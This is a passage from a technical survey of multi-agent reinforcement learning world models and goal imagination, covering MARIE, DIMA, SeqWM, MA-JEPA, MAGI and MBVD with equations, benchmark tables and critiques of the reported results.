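MARIE keeps the predictions local but gives each local model information about what the rest of the team is doing. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) build it from three networks in *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*.

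The first turns each agent's observation into $K$ discrete codes, much as a language model's tokenizer turns text into tokens. The second is a Perceiver, a type of transformer that compresses a long input into a short output. It takes the codes and actions of all $n$ agents at one time step, $n(K+1)$ tokens in total, and returns one summary $e^i$ per agent. With 16 codes per observation, ten agents would produce 170 tokens, so the input grows in proportion to the team. The third network is a transformer that all the agents share. It predicts agent $i$'s next observation one code at a time:

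$$\hat{x}^i_{t+1,k} \sim p\left(\cdot \mid x^i_{\le t},\, a^i_{\le t},\, e^i_{\le t},\, \hat{x}^i_{t+1,<k}\right)$$

Here $x^i$ stands for the agent's codes and $a^i$ for its actions. The same transformer predicts the reward and whether the episode continues.

In the example with the two Marines, the summary can give A's model the information that B is firing, which removes the uncertainty about the kill. Predictions of chance events can still differ between agents, because the transformer draws each agent's next observation separately. If a shot hits half the time, the models of two agents watching it can predict different outcomes half the time.

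MARIE's policies learn from imagined observations, while a central critic network estimates values from the observations of all agents. After training, the agents act without the world model. Zhang and colleagues report that, on SMAC with limited data, MARIE needed less experience to learn than both model-free and earlier model-based methods, and performed better overall.

### Training local models against errors that spread

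In a MARIE rollout, the Perceiver computes its summaries from predicted observations, so an error about one agent can reach every other agent's model at the next step. To address this problem in local models, Wu and colleagues treat the models as agents whose actions are predictions, and the current policies as part of the environment. They train the models to minimize prediction error summed over several steps and over the whole team.

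To choose a prediction, the method simulates a few steps ahead from several candidates and keeps the one with the lowest estimated total error. Suppose one candidate has an error of 0.10 now but leads to errors of 0.50 in teammates' models later, while another has an error of 0.12 now and 0.20 later. The method chooses the second, although ordinary one-step training would favour the first. This is consistent with its slower build-up of errors on 2c_vs_64zg. The method searches only over predictions, and the team's actions still come from the policies.

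### DIMA's agent-by-agent denoising

DIMA (Zhang et al., 2025) returns to a single central prediction of the global state. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data and can then generate new data by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. At each stage, DIMA takes one agent's action as input.

For the three robots and their landmarks, the model starts with random numbers in place of the robots' next positions. The denoiser takes these numbers, the current state and robot 3's action, and produces a less noisy version. It then repeats this with robot 2's action and finally with robot 1's, which gives the predicted next state. In symbols, with $s^{(n)}$ as pure noise and $s^{(0)}$ as the prediction,

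$$P\left(s^{(0)}, \dots, s^{(n)} \mid s_t, a^{1:n}\right) = p\left(s^{(n)}\right)\prod_{k=1}^{n} p\left(s^{(k-1)} \mid s^{(k)}, a^k, s_t\right)$$

Training does not run through this sequence. It takes a recorded next state, adds a random amount of noise, picks one agent at random, and adjusts the denoiser $D$ to recover the original:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\| D\left(s^{\tau}_{t+1};\, \sigma(\tau),\, s_t,\, a^k_t\right) - s_{t+1} \right\|^2$$

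where $\sigma(\tau)$ is the amount of noise. Because any agent can come with any noise level, the denoiser learns to accept the agents in any order. It also receives the two previous states and joint actions as context. A separate transformer predicts the reward from whole joint actions, and a decoder turns the predicted state into an observation for each agent's policy.

### What the drop in complexity refers to

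Zhang and colleagues first write that DIMA's computational complexity grows linearly with the dimension of the state, regardless of the number of agents, and later that the difficulty of modelling grows linearly with the number of agents. Both statements rest on a count of possible inputs. For $n$ agents with $|A|$ actions each, a conventional denoising stage must handle $|\mathbb{S}| \times |A|^n \times |\mathbb{S}|$ combinations of current state, joint action and noisy next state. A DIMA stage handles $|\mathbb{S}| \times |A| \times |\mathbb{S}|$. With ten agents and five actions each, a DIMA stage has 5 possible action inputs instead of 9.8 million.

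Splitting the joint action by agent does not reduce DIMA's computing time. A conventional network would take the same joint action as a list of 50 numbers, whereas DIMA needs at least ten stages to process ten agents one at a time. The split does not reduce the computation needed for search either, since DIMA only trains policies.

The smaller input also has a drawback. Each stage receives only one agent's current action, so the partly denoised state has to carry all the information about the others. Suppose a crate moves one metre for each robot that pushes it, and in the training data each of two robots pushed half the time, independently of the other. If both push, the crate moves two metres. The first stage receives only robot 2's push, so its best estimate is 1.5 metres. The second stage receives only robot 1's push, which is compatible with one metre or two, and a noisy state centred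 on 1.5 favours neither. Even a perfectly trained two-stage model therefore predicts 1.5 metres on average.

The formula for DIMA's stages assumes something about the environment that does not hold for the crate. This may do little harm in practice, because the other agents' next actions can often be predicted from the current state and recent history, especially once their policies have settled. The error would be largest for joint actions that differ from what the team usually does, which are the ones a planner most needs to compare.

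### DIMA's results

The main test used multi-agent MuJoCo, with four training runs per method and one million steps of experience. The baselines were MARIE, MAMBA and three model-free methods, MAPPO, HAPPO and HASAC. All the model-based methods used imagined rollouts of 15 steps. In the task names, "2x3" means two agents with three joints each.

| Task | Agents | DIMA | MARIE | MAMBA | Best model-free method |
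|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4 | 2 | 4,881 ± 756 | 4,471 ± 553 | 1,314 ± 756 | 1,716 ± 449 |
| Ant 4x2 | 4 | 4,766 ± 450 | 1,173 ± 136 | 1,618 ± 931 | 1,917 ± 253 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 2 | 6,370 ± 121 | 4,045 ± 275 | 2,813 ± 1,580 | 3,196 ± 75 |
| HalfCheetah 3x2 | 3 | 6,175 ± 212 | 2,380 ± 1,145 | 3,029 ± 798 | 3,402 ± 317 |
| HalfCheetah 6x1 | 6 | 5,643 ± 163 | 1,738 ± 1,213 | 1,848 ± 220 | 2,939 ± 1,113 |
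| Walker 2x3 | 2 | 3,329 ± 1,056 | 2,822 ± 997 | 124 ± 19 | 1,135 ± 210 |
| Walker 3x2 | 3 | 4,084 ± 357 | 604 ± 349 | 466 ± 103 | 1,004 ± 480 |

Comparing the rows for a single robot is more informative than the overall ranking, because only the division into agents changes. When HalfCheetah goes from two agents to six, DIMA's return falls by 11 per cent and MARIE's by 57 per cent. On Ant, MARIE comes close to DIMA's return with two agents but gets only a quarter of it with four. Local models thus seem to perform much worse when each one covers a smaller part of a tightly connected body.

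Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of DIMA that receives the whole joint action at every denoising stage. Its returns were about as good overall, though they varied more between runs. Most of DIMA's lead over MARIE must therefore come from something other than feeding in the actions one agent at a time, such as predicting the global state directly or using diffusion.

A second benchmark, Bi-DexHands, has two simulated hands, each an agent with 26 controls. After 300,000 steps, DIMA had the highest return on all four tasks. On the task of opening a door outwards, it scored 367, compared with 222 for HASAC, the best baseline. MARIE ran out of memory on this benchmark, so DIMA could not be compared with it.

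Evidence about DIMA's accuracy over long rollouts is mostly visual. On Ant with two agents, its imagined robot stayed close to the real one for all 15 steps, while MARIE's and MAMBA's were visibly distorted at some steps. Zhang and colleagues expect difficulties with hundreds of agents and suggest handling agents in groups.

### SeqWM's chain of plans

Unlike DIMA, SeqWM has no central model. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models*, give each robot its own networks, with no shared parameters. Robot $i$ encodes its observation as a hidden state $z^i$ and predicts the next one from its own action $a^i$ and a message $m^i$:

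$$z^i_{\text{next}} = f_i(z^i, a^i, m^i), \qquad m^{i+1} = m^i \oplus (z^i, a^i)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the robot appends its own state and action to the message and passes it on. Robot 1 starts with an empty message, robot 2 receives robot 1's state and action, and so on.

Each robot plans three steps ahead using a sampling method called model predictive path integral control. It draws 512 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution and 24 from its policy network, and simulates them all with its own model. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to a critic's estimate of the rewards after those steps. The robot refits the distribution to the 64 best sequences and repeats the process six times, then sends its chosen actions and predicted states to the next robot.

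Each robot evaluates 6 × 536 = 3,216 sequences per decision, and the team's total grows in proportion to the number of robots. Testing every combination of two robots' candidates would take 536² = 287,296 evaluations in each of the six rounds.

SeqWM resembles Bertsekas's one-at-a-time rollout, but Bertsekas's planner simulates the later agents under a base policy, while SeqWM's first robot has no input for the later robots' actions. Its model and critic can therefore only reflect how those robots usually behaved in training.

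*COMBO* also describes a world model for planning with separate agents. It estimates the overall state from the agents' own camera views, then simulates the actions of any number of agents.

### What communication costs

Zhao and colleagues compare how much communication five methods need per decision. In their formulas, $d$ is the message size, $H$ the horizon and $K$ the number of planning rounds. MAT generates the agents' actions one after another without looking ahead, and SeqComm lets agents exchange their intentions before acting. The last column gives the results of these formulas for ten robots with SeqWM's settings, $H$ = 3 and $K$ = 6.

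| Method | Communication | Ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| MAT | $nd$ | 10$d$ |
| SeqWM | $nHd$ | 30$d$ |
| MAZero | $n^2Hd$ | 300$d$ |
| SeqComm | $2n^2Kd$ | 1,200$d$ |
| MARIE | $n^2KHd$ | 1,800$d$ |

The figure for MARIE applies only if the robots use its model to plan. As published, MARIE trains policies that act on local observations, so its agents don't need to send messages to run the model. MAZero's agents can also act without search, though they perform somewhat worse.

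SeqWM's communication figure depends on what counts as a message. If every robot broadcasts its plan once, the number of messages is proportional to the number of robots. But in a chain, each robot forwards its own plan along with all the plans it has received, so the tenth robot receives nine. For a team of ten, the links carry a total of 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 plans, and this total grows with the square of the team's size.

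SeqWM stores each robot's latest multi-step plan so that robots later in the chain don't have to wait for a new one. All the robots plan at once, so decision time does not grow with the length of the chain, but a robot may be responding to a slightly old plan. A decision in a two-hand task took 12.8 milliseconds on one graphics card.

### SeqWM in simulation and on real robots

Zhao and colleagues compared SeqWM with HASAC, MARIE, MAT and MAPPO on six Bi-DexHands tasks with two agents and three tasks with two simulated quadrupeds. The results are averages over multiple training runs, but the paper does not give the number. SeqWM learned faster and reached higher final performance on every two-hand task, and it was the only method that learned to grasp a bottle and open its cap. The quadrupeds soon reached nearly 100 per cent success at getting through a narrow gate and at herding a third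 robot. Only SeqWM learned to push a large box to its target.

Searching at the time of acting accounts for part of this. In the bottle task, the full system had a return of 480, compared with 420 for the planner without the policy network and 373 for the policy network alone. Across the six two-hand tasks, the full system scored 11 to 64 per cent higher than the policy network alone. However, SeqWM uses that network mainly to suggest actions to the planner, so the gap might have been smaller with a policy designed to act alone.

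Another experiment compared a chain of models with a central model and with independent local models. All had the same number of parameters and learned from 50,000 steps of random actions in the bottle task. The chain and the central model had similarly low prediction errors over several horizons, and both were much more accurate than the independent models. Random actions make the test demanding because a model cannot infer a teammate's next action from past behavior. But the task involved only two hands, and in a longer chain more robots must predict without knowing what the robots after them will do.

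The real-robot trials used two Unitree Go2-W quadrupeds in an 8-by-5-metre room. The robots had to push a 6-kilogram, 1.2-metre-wide box, pass through a 1-metre doorway that was too narrow for both at once, and herd a wheeled "sheep" robot into a target area. At the doorway, one robot slowed to let the other through, and the other then moved aside to make room for it. When they pushed the box, one robot provided most of the force and the other steered.

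These trials show that the learned behaviour can transfer from simulation to hardware. Zhao and colleagues describe individual runs without success rates or baselines, so the trials do not show how reliable the behaviour is. An eight-camera motion-capture system also supplied the positions of robots and objects, which removed much of the difficulty of partial observation.

### Does the order of the agents matter?

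The order in which DIMA takes the agents' actions should make no difference, because the environment receives them all at once. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 100 recorded segments of Ant with two agents, using four denoising stages and three orders: 2-1-1-2, 1-1-2-2 and 2-2-1-1. The accumulated errors were nearly the same for each order, and the imagined robots did not visibly differ until about step 12. This is good evidence for two agents, but six agents can be ordered in 720 ways. The segments also came from a trained policy, whose actions are easier to predict than unusual ones.

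In SeqWM, the order in which agents plan determines what information each one has. Suppose only robot 2's camera shows that a doorway is blocked. If robot 2 plans first, it can warn robot 1 in its message. But if robot 1 always plans first, it never receives the warning and heads for the doorway.

Going first is not always a handicap, though. In the earlier payoff table, one-at-a-time rollout could not get from (A, A), worth 5, to (B, B), worth 10. In a chain, robot 2 receives robot 1's plan and can learn to answer B with B. Once it does, robot 1's critic can learn that choosing B leads to a payoff of 10. This works only if robot 1 tries B often enough during training for robot 2 to learn its reply and for robot 1 to observe that reply.

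SeqWM randomly shuffles the order in which robots plan during training and sometimes drops messages, so that each robot learns to plan in any position. This makes the robots less dependent on one order but does not find the best order for the situation. Ten robots can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so a planner cannot try them all.

The order can also be learned or negotiated. PMAT, a successor to MAT, learns the order in which agents generate their actions. SeqComm's agents decide who goes first by comparing the value of their intentions, which is partly why SeqComm needs so much communication. It is unclear how much choosing the order well would help SeqWM, because its experiments do not compare good orders with bad ones. Choosing the order brought modest but consistent gains for the repair robots that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied.

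### MA-JEPA's two kinds of prediction

MA-JEPA uses the whole joint action to predict one step ahead, but only one agent's actions to predict further ahead. Its predictions are *embeddings*, vectors that summarize an observation, so the model does not have to reconstruct every detail of the observation.

To predict the next step, a joint predictor takes all the agents' local states and actions and produces a feature $u^i_t$ for each agent, from which it predicts the embedding of that agent's next observation. The agent's local model combines this embedding with the agent's history to form the state that its policy uses. During execution, the embedding comes from the agent's real observation instead, so the policy receives the same kind of input as in imagined rollouts and the agents can act without the joint predictor.

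For longer horizons, separate output networks predict the embedding 2, 4 or 8 steps ahead in one go:

$$\hat{e}^i_{t+h} = P_h\left(u^i_t,\; a^i_{t+1}, \dots, a^i_{t+h-1}\right)$$

The feature $u^i_t$ contains information about the current joint action, but for later steps the network receives only agent $i$'s own actions. For eight Marines and eight steps, it takes 8 + 7 = 15 actions as input, whereas a fully action-conditioned prediction would take 64. The teammates' later actions remain implicit in the training data, as in state-only prediction. Such a network could estimate what happens if one Marine retreats while the others behave as usual, but it could not compare that with a retreat by the whole team.

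Kaplowitz and colleagues use these longer predictions only to improve the representations that the networks learn. An extra loss replaces the agent's last action with each legal alternative and favours predictions that distinguish the real action from the others, even when two actions have the same outcome, such as walking into a wall and standing still. The one-step predictor generates the imagined experience for the policies by running on its own output for five steps. Part of the training penalizes errors after two, four and five such steps, with much the same aim as Wu and colleagues' method.

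The experiments compared MA-JEPA with three model-free methods (MAPPO, QMIX and MAT) and with DMAWM, another world model that combines local modules with a shared model of the environment. They covered eight SMAC maps with teams of 2 to 10 agents and up to three training runs per method. The budget was 100,000 steps on six maps, 200,000 on 2c_vs_64zg and 400,000 on corridor. MA-JEPA won more often than the best model-free method on seven maps, and on three of those no model-free method won a battle.

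MA-JEPA's results were close to DMAWM's. MA-JEPA had or shared the highest average win rate on four maps, but its leads on MMM (91 against 90 per cent) and 2c_vs_64zg (78 against 75 per cent) were well within the variation between runs. On corridor it won 66 ± 4 per cent of battles against 50 ± 45 for DMAWM, so its main advantage there was consistency. All the ablations kept the longer predictions and changed how the joint predictor's losses affect the local models, so they do not show how much the longer predictions helped.

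MA-JEPA did clearly worse than DMAWM on 3s_vs_4z, winning 74 per cent of battles compared with 96 per cent. To win on this map, a unit must repeatedly approach an enemy, hit it and run away. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that this pattern extends well beyond the five steps that the model imagines during policy training.

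## Predicting a shared goal state several steps ahead

MA-JEPA's longer predictions take one agent's future actions as input, whereas a state-only prediction takes no actions. If the state-only prediction is a distribution over future states, a planner can pick a good state from it as a goal for the whole team and let each agent's policy select the actions to reach it.

### Averaging over the team's actions

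A state-only model still depends on what the agents do. One step ahead, its prediction is

$$p^{\pi}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s_t)\,T(s_t, \mathbf{a}, s_{t+1})$$

This is the action-conditioned prediction $T$ averaged over all joint actions, each weighted by the probability that the current policies would take it. Over $c$ steps, the average covers every sequence of joint actions and intermediate states:

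$$p^{\pi}(s_{t+c} \mid s_t) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_t,\, s_{t+1},\, \dots,\, \mathbf{a}_{t+c-1}}\; \prod_{k=t}^{t+c-1} \pi(\mathbf{a}_k \mid s_k)\,T(s_k, \mathbf{a}_k, s_{k+1})$$

If the policies depend on the agents' histories, the average also covers the histories that could have led to $s_t$.

If two robots each push the crate half the time, a state-only model predicts a 25 per cent chance of it staying put, a 50 per cent chance of it moving one metre and a 25 per cent chance of it moving two. An action-conditioned model would predict the distance with certainty for each of the four joint actions.

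The number of these sequences grows exponentially with team size and horizon, so computing the sum directly is infeasible for all but the smallest teams. But when the team acts, its policies sample the joint actions and the environment samples the resulting states, so every recorded pair $(s_t, s_{t+c})$ is a sample from the averaged distribution. An episode with 25 recorded states supplies 21 such pairs for $c = 4$. A network can learn from these pairs to predict $s_{t+c}$ from $s_t$ without receiving any actions. It predicts step $c$ directly, so it never feeds its own predictions back in as a rollout would.

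The distribution still becomes harder to learn as the team grows because the state gains dimensions, but the number of joint actions doesn't add to the difficulty. The average also depends on the policies that produced the data. Pairs recorded a thousand episodes ago reflect how the team behaved then, and no pairs record the results of behavior the team never tries.

### How MAGI imagines a goal

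Multi-agent Goal Imagination (MAGI) uses a state-only model to give all the agents a common target. *Reaching Consensus in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Goal Imagination* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) as this model. The CVAE represents uncertainty about the future with a vector of hidden variables $z$. One value of $z$ might stand for robot 1 going to the left landmark, and another for it going to the right one.

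The CVAE has three parts. The encoder $q(z \mid s_{t+c}, s_t)$ receives both states of a recorded pair and infers which values of $z$ could account for the change. The decoder $p_{dec}(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, z)$ reconstructs the later state from the earlier one and $z$. The prior $p_{prior}(z \mid s_t)$ has only the current state, and learns to anticipate the encoder's answer. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z \mid s_{t+c}, s_t)\,\|\,p_{prior}(z \mid s_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p_{dec}(s_{t+c} \mid s_t, z)\right]$$

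The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It keeps the encoder from storing details in $z$ that the prior could not predict. The second term penalizes poor reconstructions. To predict a new future, MAGI draws $z$ using the prior and decodes it.

The prior gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. MAGI draws $M$ values of $\epsilon$ uniformly between $-D$ and $D$, sets $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ for each, and decodes them into $M$ candidate states. A *goal critic* $V^g$ then estimates the value of each candidate, and the best one becomes the goal:

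$$s^g_t = \arg\max_{\hat{s}^i_{t+c}} V^g(\hat{s}^i_{t+c}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, M$$

Uniform sampling gives the candidates more unusual futures than the prior implies. Wang and colleagues wanted this because it brings in unexplored states. If $D$ were 2, half of the draws for each coordinate of $z$ would lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, compared with about a third under a normal distribution. The goal therefore resembles an ambitious forecast more than a typical one.

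The goal critic learns from real states. Training moves $V^g(s_t)$ towards the average of the agents' own critics, $Q^i(s_t, a^i_t)$, for the actions they took. The critic scores only the state at the end of the $c$ steps, so collecting a treasure on the way affects the score only if it changes what the team can earn afterwards.

Choosing among sampled goal states has the same weakness as choosing among sampled joint actions, which is that good samples become rare as the team grows. If each robot independently ends up somewhere useful in half of the candidates, about one candidate in eight is good for every robot in a team of three, but only one in 1,024 is for a team of ten. Good states become more common in the predicted distribution as the policies improve.

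Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the samples with a learned *goal actor*, a network that takes $s_t$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and outputs $\epsilon$. They train it to increase $V^g$ of the decoded state, using the gradient of the critic through the decoder. Each decision then requires one decoding and no comparison of candidates, but there is another network to train.

### From the goal to each agent's actions

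One of the two ways the goal affects the agents is through a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes the goal as input and produces the weights of each agent's policy, so the goal can change how an agent responds to everything it observes. For example, if the goal places a robot beyond a doorway, the robot might pass a nearby landmark where it would otherwise have stopped.

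During training, each agent also receives an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the algorithm adds to the environment's reward:

$$r^{i,in}_t = d\left(u_i(s^g_t), v_i(s_t)\right) - d\left(u_i(s^g_t), v_i(s_{t+1})\right)$$

In the main experiments, $u_i$ extracts agent $i$'s position from the goal, $v_i$ extracts its actual position, and $d$ is the distance between them. The bonus is positive if the agent has moved closer to its place in the goal. Each agent trains on the shared reward plus $\lambda$ times its own bonus, with $\lambda = 0.001$.

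If the goal stayed the same for a whole episode, the bonuses would add up to the agent's distance from it at the start minus the distance at the end. Wandering about would earn nothing, because every step away would cancel a step closer. In MAGI's formula, however, the goal has a time index and can change at every step, which breaks the cancellation. Writing $g_t$ for the agent's place in the goal and $x_t$ for its position, the bonuses over $T$ steps add up to

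$$d(g_0, x_0) - d(g_{T-1}, x_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left[d(g_t, x_t) - d(g_{t-1}, x_t)\right]$$

and the sum at the end grows whenever the goal jumps away from the agent. Suppose a robot stands at 0 on a line, and its goal is at 5 on even steps and at −5 on odd ones. By stepping to 1 and back to 0, it earns a bonus of 1 every time and gets nowhere. With the goal fixed at 5, it could never earn more than 5 in total.

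Such flickering is quite possible when several assignments of robots to landmarks are almost equally good. The small $\lambda$ limits its effect, because a robot that moves one unit closer to an uncovered landmark can raise the shared reward by 1 but its own weighted bonus by only 0.001. Keeping each goal for $c$ steps would restore the cancellation within that period, but the team would respond more slowly if one robot got stuck.

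Positions are not always a sensible measure of progress, so Wang and colleagues give a second version of the bonus. It passes the goal, the current state and the next state through the CVAE's encoder and compares the results by KL divergence. This version performed competitively on the one task where they tried it. Because it compares whole states, it gives all the agents the same bonus, without the individual feedback that the first version provides.

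### One decision for three robots

Suppose three robots stand at 3, 4 and 8 on a line, with landmarks at 0, 5 and 10. The distances from the landmarks to their nearest robots are 3, 1 and 2, so the shared reward is −6. MAGI decodes three candidate states for four steps ahead. For simplicity, let each candidate's value under the goal critic be its reward, ignoring collisions.

| Candidate | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Value |
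|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Second | 1 | 5 | 10 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 4 | 9 | −2 |

The second candidate becomes the goal, and the hypernetwork turns it into weights for the three policies. Robot 1 moves from 3 to 2, which halves its distance from its place in the goal and gives it a weighted bonus of 0.001. Robot 2 moves to 5 and robot 3 to 9, and the shared reward rises to −3. At the next step, MAGI generates new candidates from positions 2, 5 and 9, and may now draw one with a robot on every landmark.

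The model decoded three states to reach this decision. If each robot can move left, move right or stay, an exhaustive planner would have to compare 3¹² = 531,441 sequences of joint actions over the same four steps. The shared goal also determined which robot should take the middle landmark, which robots 1 and 2 might otherwise both have headed for. But the goal doesn't specify any moves, so the team depends on policies that have already learned how to reach goals of this kind.

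### What the team needs when it acts

The CVAE takes the full state as input, so during execution something has to collect every agent's position, compute the goal and send it out, at every step if the goal changes that often. In the problem Wang and colleagues define, each policy takes the full state, so the information the CVAE needs is already available. Robots with only their own cameras would need a central link. If each robot instead ran the CVAE on its own partial view, the robots could end up with different goals rather than a shared one.

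Many real teams do have a central operator, and *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) lists ride-hailing dispatch, traffic signals, warehouse robots and emergency fleets as examples. Its method, CMAT, computes a shared vector called a latent consensus before any agent acts, and conditions every agent's action on it. The consensus serves the same purpose as MAGI's goal, but it is not a predicted state, so an observer could not check afterwards whether the team reached it.

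### MAGI's results with three to ten agents

Wang and colleagues tested MAGI in the Multi-Agent Particle Environments and Google Research Football. In the particle tasks, they built it on DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, set the horizon to four steps, and ran each experiment 32 times.

| Task | Team | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 agents cover 3 landmarks | Learning baselines and two planners |
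| Treasure Collection | 3 agents collect 6 treasures | Learning baselines |
| Predator-Prey | 3 slow predators chase 1 fast prey | Learning baselines |
| Keep Away | 3 slow guards protect 3 treasures from 1 fast thief | Learning baselines |
| Ten-agent Treasure Collection | 10 agents collect 20 treasures | DDPG and MADDPG |
| Football | 3 against 3, 4 against 4, 5 against 5 | PPO |

The learning baselines were DDPG in separate and centralized forms, MADDPG and FACMAC (which use team-wide information only in training), Feudal Networks (FuN, in which a high-level policy sets hidden goals) and I2A, whose policy takes imagined rollouts as input. MAGI learned faster and ended with higher scores than all of them on all four three-agent tasks. Its lead over MADDPG and FACMAC may come partly from using the full state when acting, but that cannot fully explain the lead because MAGI also beat the centralized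 version of DDPG.

The two planners were model predictive control (MPC), which searches with a learned one-step model, and Conditional-TSM, a multi-step generative model. Both used the same horizon as MAGI. On Navigation, MAGI's average reward was −11.1, compared with −17.6 for MPC and −20.3 for Conditional-TSM. Wang and colleagues attribute MAGI's higher reward to its direct long-range prediction, which avoids compounding errors. However, they did not measure prediction errors, and the methods differ in other ways, such as MAGI acting through a trained policy while MPC searches for its actions.

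Wang and colleagues ran the action-conditioned planners only on Navigation, which has three agents, because learning dynamics models for the other tasks would have taken too much computation. One motive for MAGI is that action-conditioned planning becomes harder as a team grows, but a comparison at a single team size cannot show whether the gap between the two approaches widens with team size, or how quickly. MAGI also improved on DDPG and MADDPG with ten agents, but neither of those methods plans.

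The computing times are more informative, although they aren't broken down by team size either. MAGI took 1.22 times as long as DDPG to choose an action and 1.54 times as long to train. I2A took 286 times as long to choose an action and 15 times as long to train. Imagined rollouts can therefore take much longer than decoding a few future states, at least in that implementation.

For football, Wang and colleagues built MAGI on the PPO algorithm and extended the horizon to 16 steps. Each side has a goalkeeper and two to four other players, and the game's built-in program controls the opponents. MAGI had a better average goal difference than PPO at all three team sizes. These results suggest that imagined goal states can help in a harder game, but PPO was the only baseline, so they do not show how MAGI compares with other ways of looking ahead.

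Two further experiments on Navigation varied how goals were chosen and how far ahead they lay. With a single sample per decision, MAGI did no better than plain DDPG, and its performance rose steadily with more samples. This is good evidence that selection matters. One random sample only describes somewhere the team might go anyway, so following it adds little. The learned goal actor did about as well as sampling. In the second experiment, performance fell when the horizon was too short or too long. A goal one step away offers little guidance, and the agents may be unable to reach a distant one.

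Neither experiment separated the effect of the hypernetwork from that of the intrinsic reward. Since that reward is small, the hypernetwork probably contributes more. Plots of the imagined positions show the model and the policies improving together. After a million training steps, the goals were far from the landmarks and the agents failed to reach them. After 20 million, the predicted positions clustered near the landmarks and the agents followed their goals closely.

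### Imagined futures without a goal

Model-based value decomposition (MBVD), from *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), also predicts where the team's current policies will lead. It uses this prediction to help estimate how good the team's present actions are, but it does not select a goal.

MBVD extends QMIX, in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and a *mixing network* combines these estimates into a value for the team. The team's estimated value never falls when one agent's estimate rises, so the agents can find the joint action with the highest estimated value by each choosing the action with its own highest estimate.

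An encoder turns the agents' histories into a latent state for the whole team. The agents' networks select the joint action with the highest current estimates, and a transition model uses this action to predict the next latent state. A decoder then estimates the agents' histories at that point so that the agents can choose again. After three steps, a recurrent network compresses the sequence of latent states into one vector, which goes into the mixing network along with the real state.

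The transition model takes joint actions as input, so it could in principle be used to compare alternatives, but MBVD doesn't use it that way. It imagines one joint action per step, so three steps take three calls to the model. A full search over three steps on 2c_vs_64zg would cover up to 4,900³ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ sequences. In terms of the averaging identity, MBVD follows a single path under the current policies, while MAGI samples from the whole distribution of end points.

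MBVD has a practical advantage over MAGI because its agents don't need the imagined futures after training. QMIX uses its mixing network only to learn, so the trained agents can act on their own histories. However, they then have no prediction during a battle of where their teammates are heading.

Xu and colleagues compared MBVD with QMIX and five other value-decomposition methods on SMAC. MBVD performed best on most maps, with the clearest gains on hard ones such as 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. It also learned fastest in three short football exercises and beat QMIX on all four tasks in a version of multi-agent MuJoCo with discrete actions.

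In an experiment on 2c_vs_64zg, Xu and colleagues gave the mixing network the next few states from the recorded battle instead of imagined ones, and the team failed to solve the task. They conclude that the learned transition model is essential. The team probably failed because the recorded states resulted from older policies and exploratory moves, whereas the imagined ones follow from the team's current policies. MAGI's CVAE learns from recorded pairs, so it could suffer from the same mismatch if the pairs are old.

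MBVD, like MAGI, worked best with rollouts of intermediate length. With very short rollouts it did no better than QMIX, and much longer ones stopped helping as errors accumulated. The best length varied by task, and Xu and colleagues had to set it by hand.

*Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Joint State-Action Learned Embeddings* (Wang and Meger, 2026) keeps this design and trains the model on embeddings that combine states with actions. Its method, MMSA, also passes an imagined rollout to the mixing network and sets no goal. MMSA matched or exceeded its baselines on StarCraft, multi-agent MuJoCo and Level-Based Foraging, where agents collect food together.

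### Other sources of a team's goal

Some methods avoid MAGI's shifting target by rewarding progress along a whole path. LAGMA (Na and Moon, 2024) compresses states into a limited set of codes, generates a sequence of codes that leads to success, and gives agents a bonus for moving towards that sequence. It outperformed existing methods in StarCraft and football, including StarCraft battles with sparse rewards. However, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* that LAGMA's guidance starts only once the team has found some reward.

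A shared goal also has to be divided among the agents. MAGI's bonus uses each agent's position, which leaves out anything else the team is supposed to change, such as the position of a crate. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) gives each agent the parts of the goal state that its actions can affect. If all three robots can push the crate, each robot's goal includes the target positions of the crate and of that robot, but not those of the other two robots. The individual goals cannot contradict one another because they are all parts of the same state.

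When agents set goals separately, nothing guarantees that those goals are compatible. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), each agent's high-level policy uses information about nearby agents and obstacles to choose a target position for that agent. This needs no central state, but two agents can choose conflicting targets if their policies have not learned to avoid it. *MASTARS* (2026) also works agent by agent, but to create extra training data. It finds the moment in a recorded trajectory when an agent's situation had the highest estimated value, keeps everything up to that point, and generates a new continuation.

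If a user can describe success, the team may not need to imagine goals. Nimonkar and colleagues gave agents a fixed goal, such as defeating all enemies, without subgoals or intrinsic reward. Each agent learned which of its own actions made the team more likely to reach that goal later. In five environments that rewarded only success, this was the only method to succeed at all in four, and it nearly tripled the win rate in the fifth. An imagined goal is more useful when the reward is a running score, as in Navigation, or when the final goal is too far away to guide the next few steps.

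### Choosing a goal that the team can reach

A high-value goal is useless if the agents cannot reach it in time. MAGI guards against this only indirectly, through $D$, which limits how far a candidate can be from the prior's mean. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026), which deals with single agents, tests reachability explicitly. It samples several subgoals, discards those that a learned value function rates as too hard to reach from the current state, and chooses among the rest.

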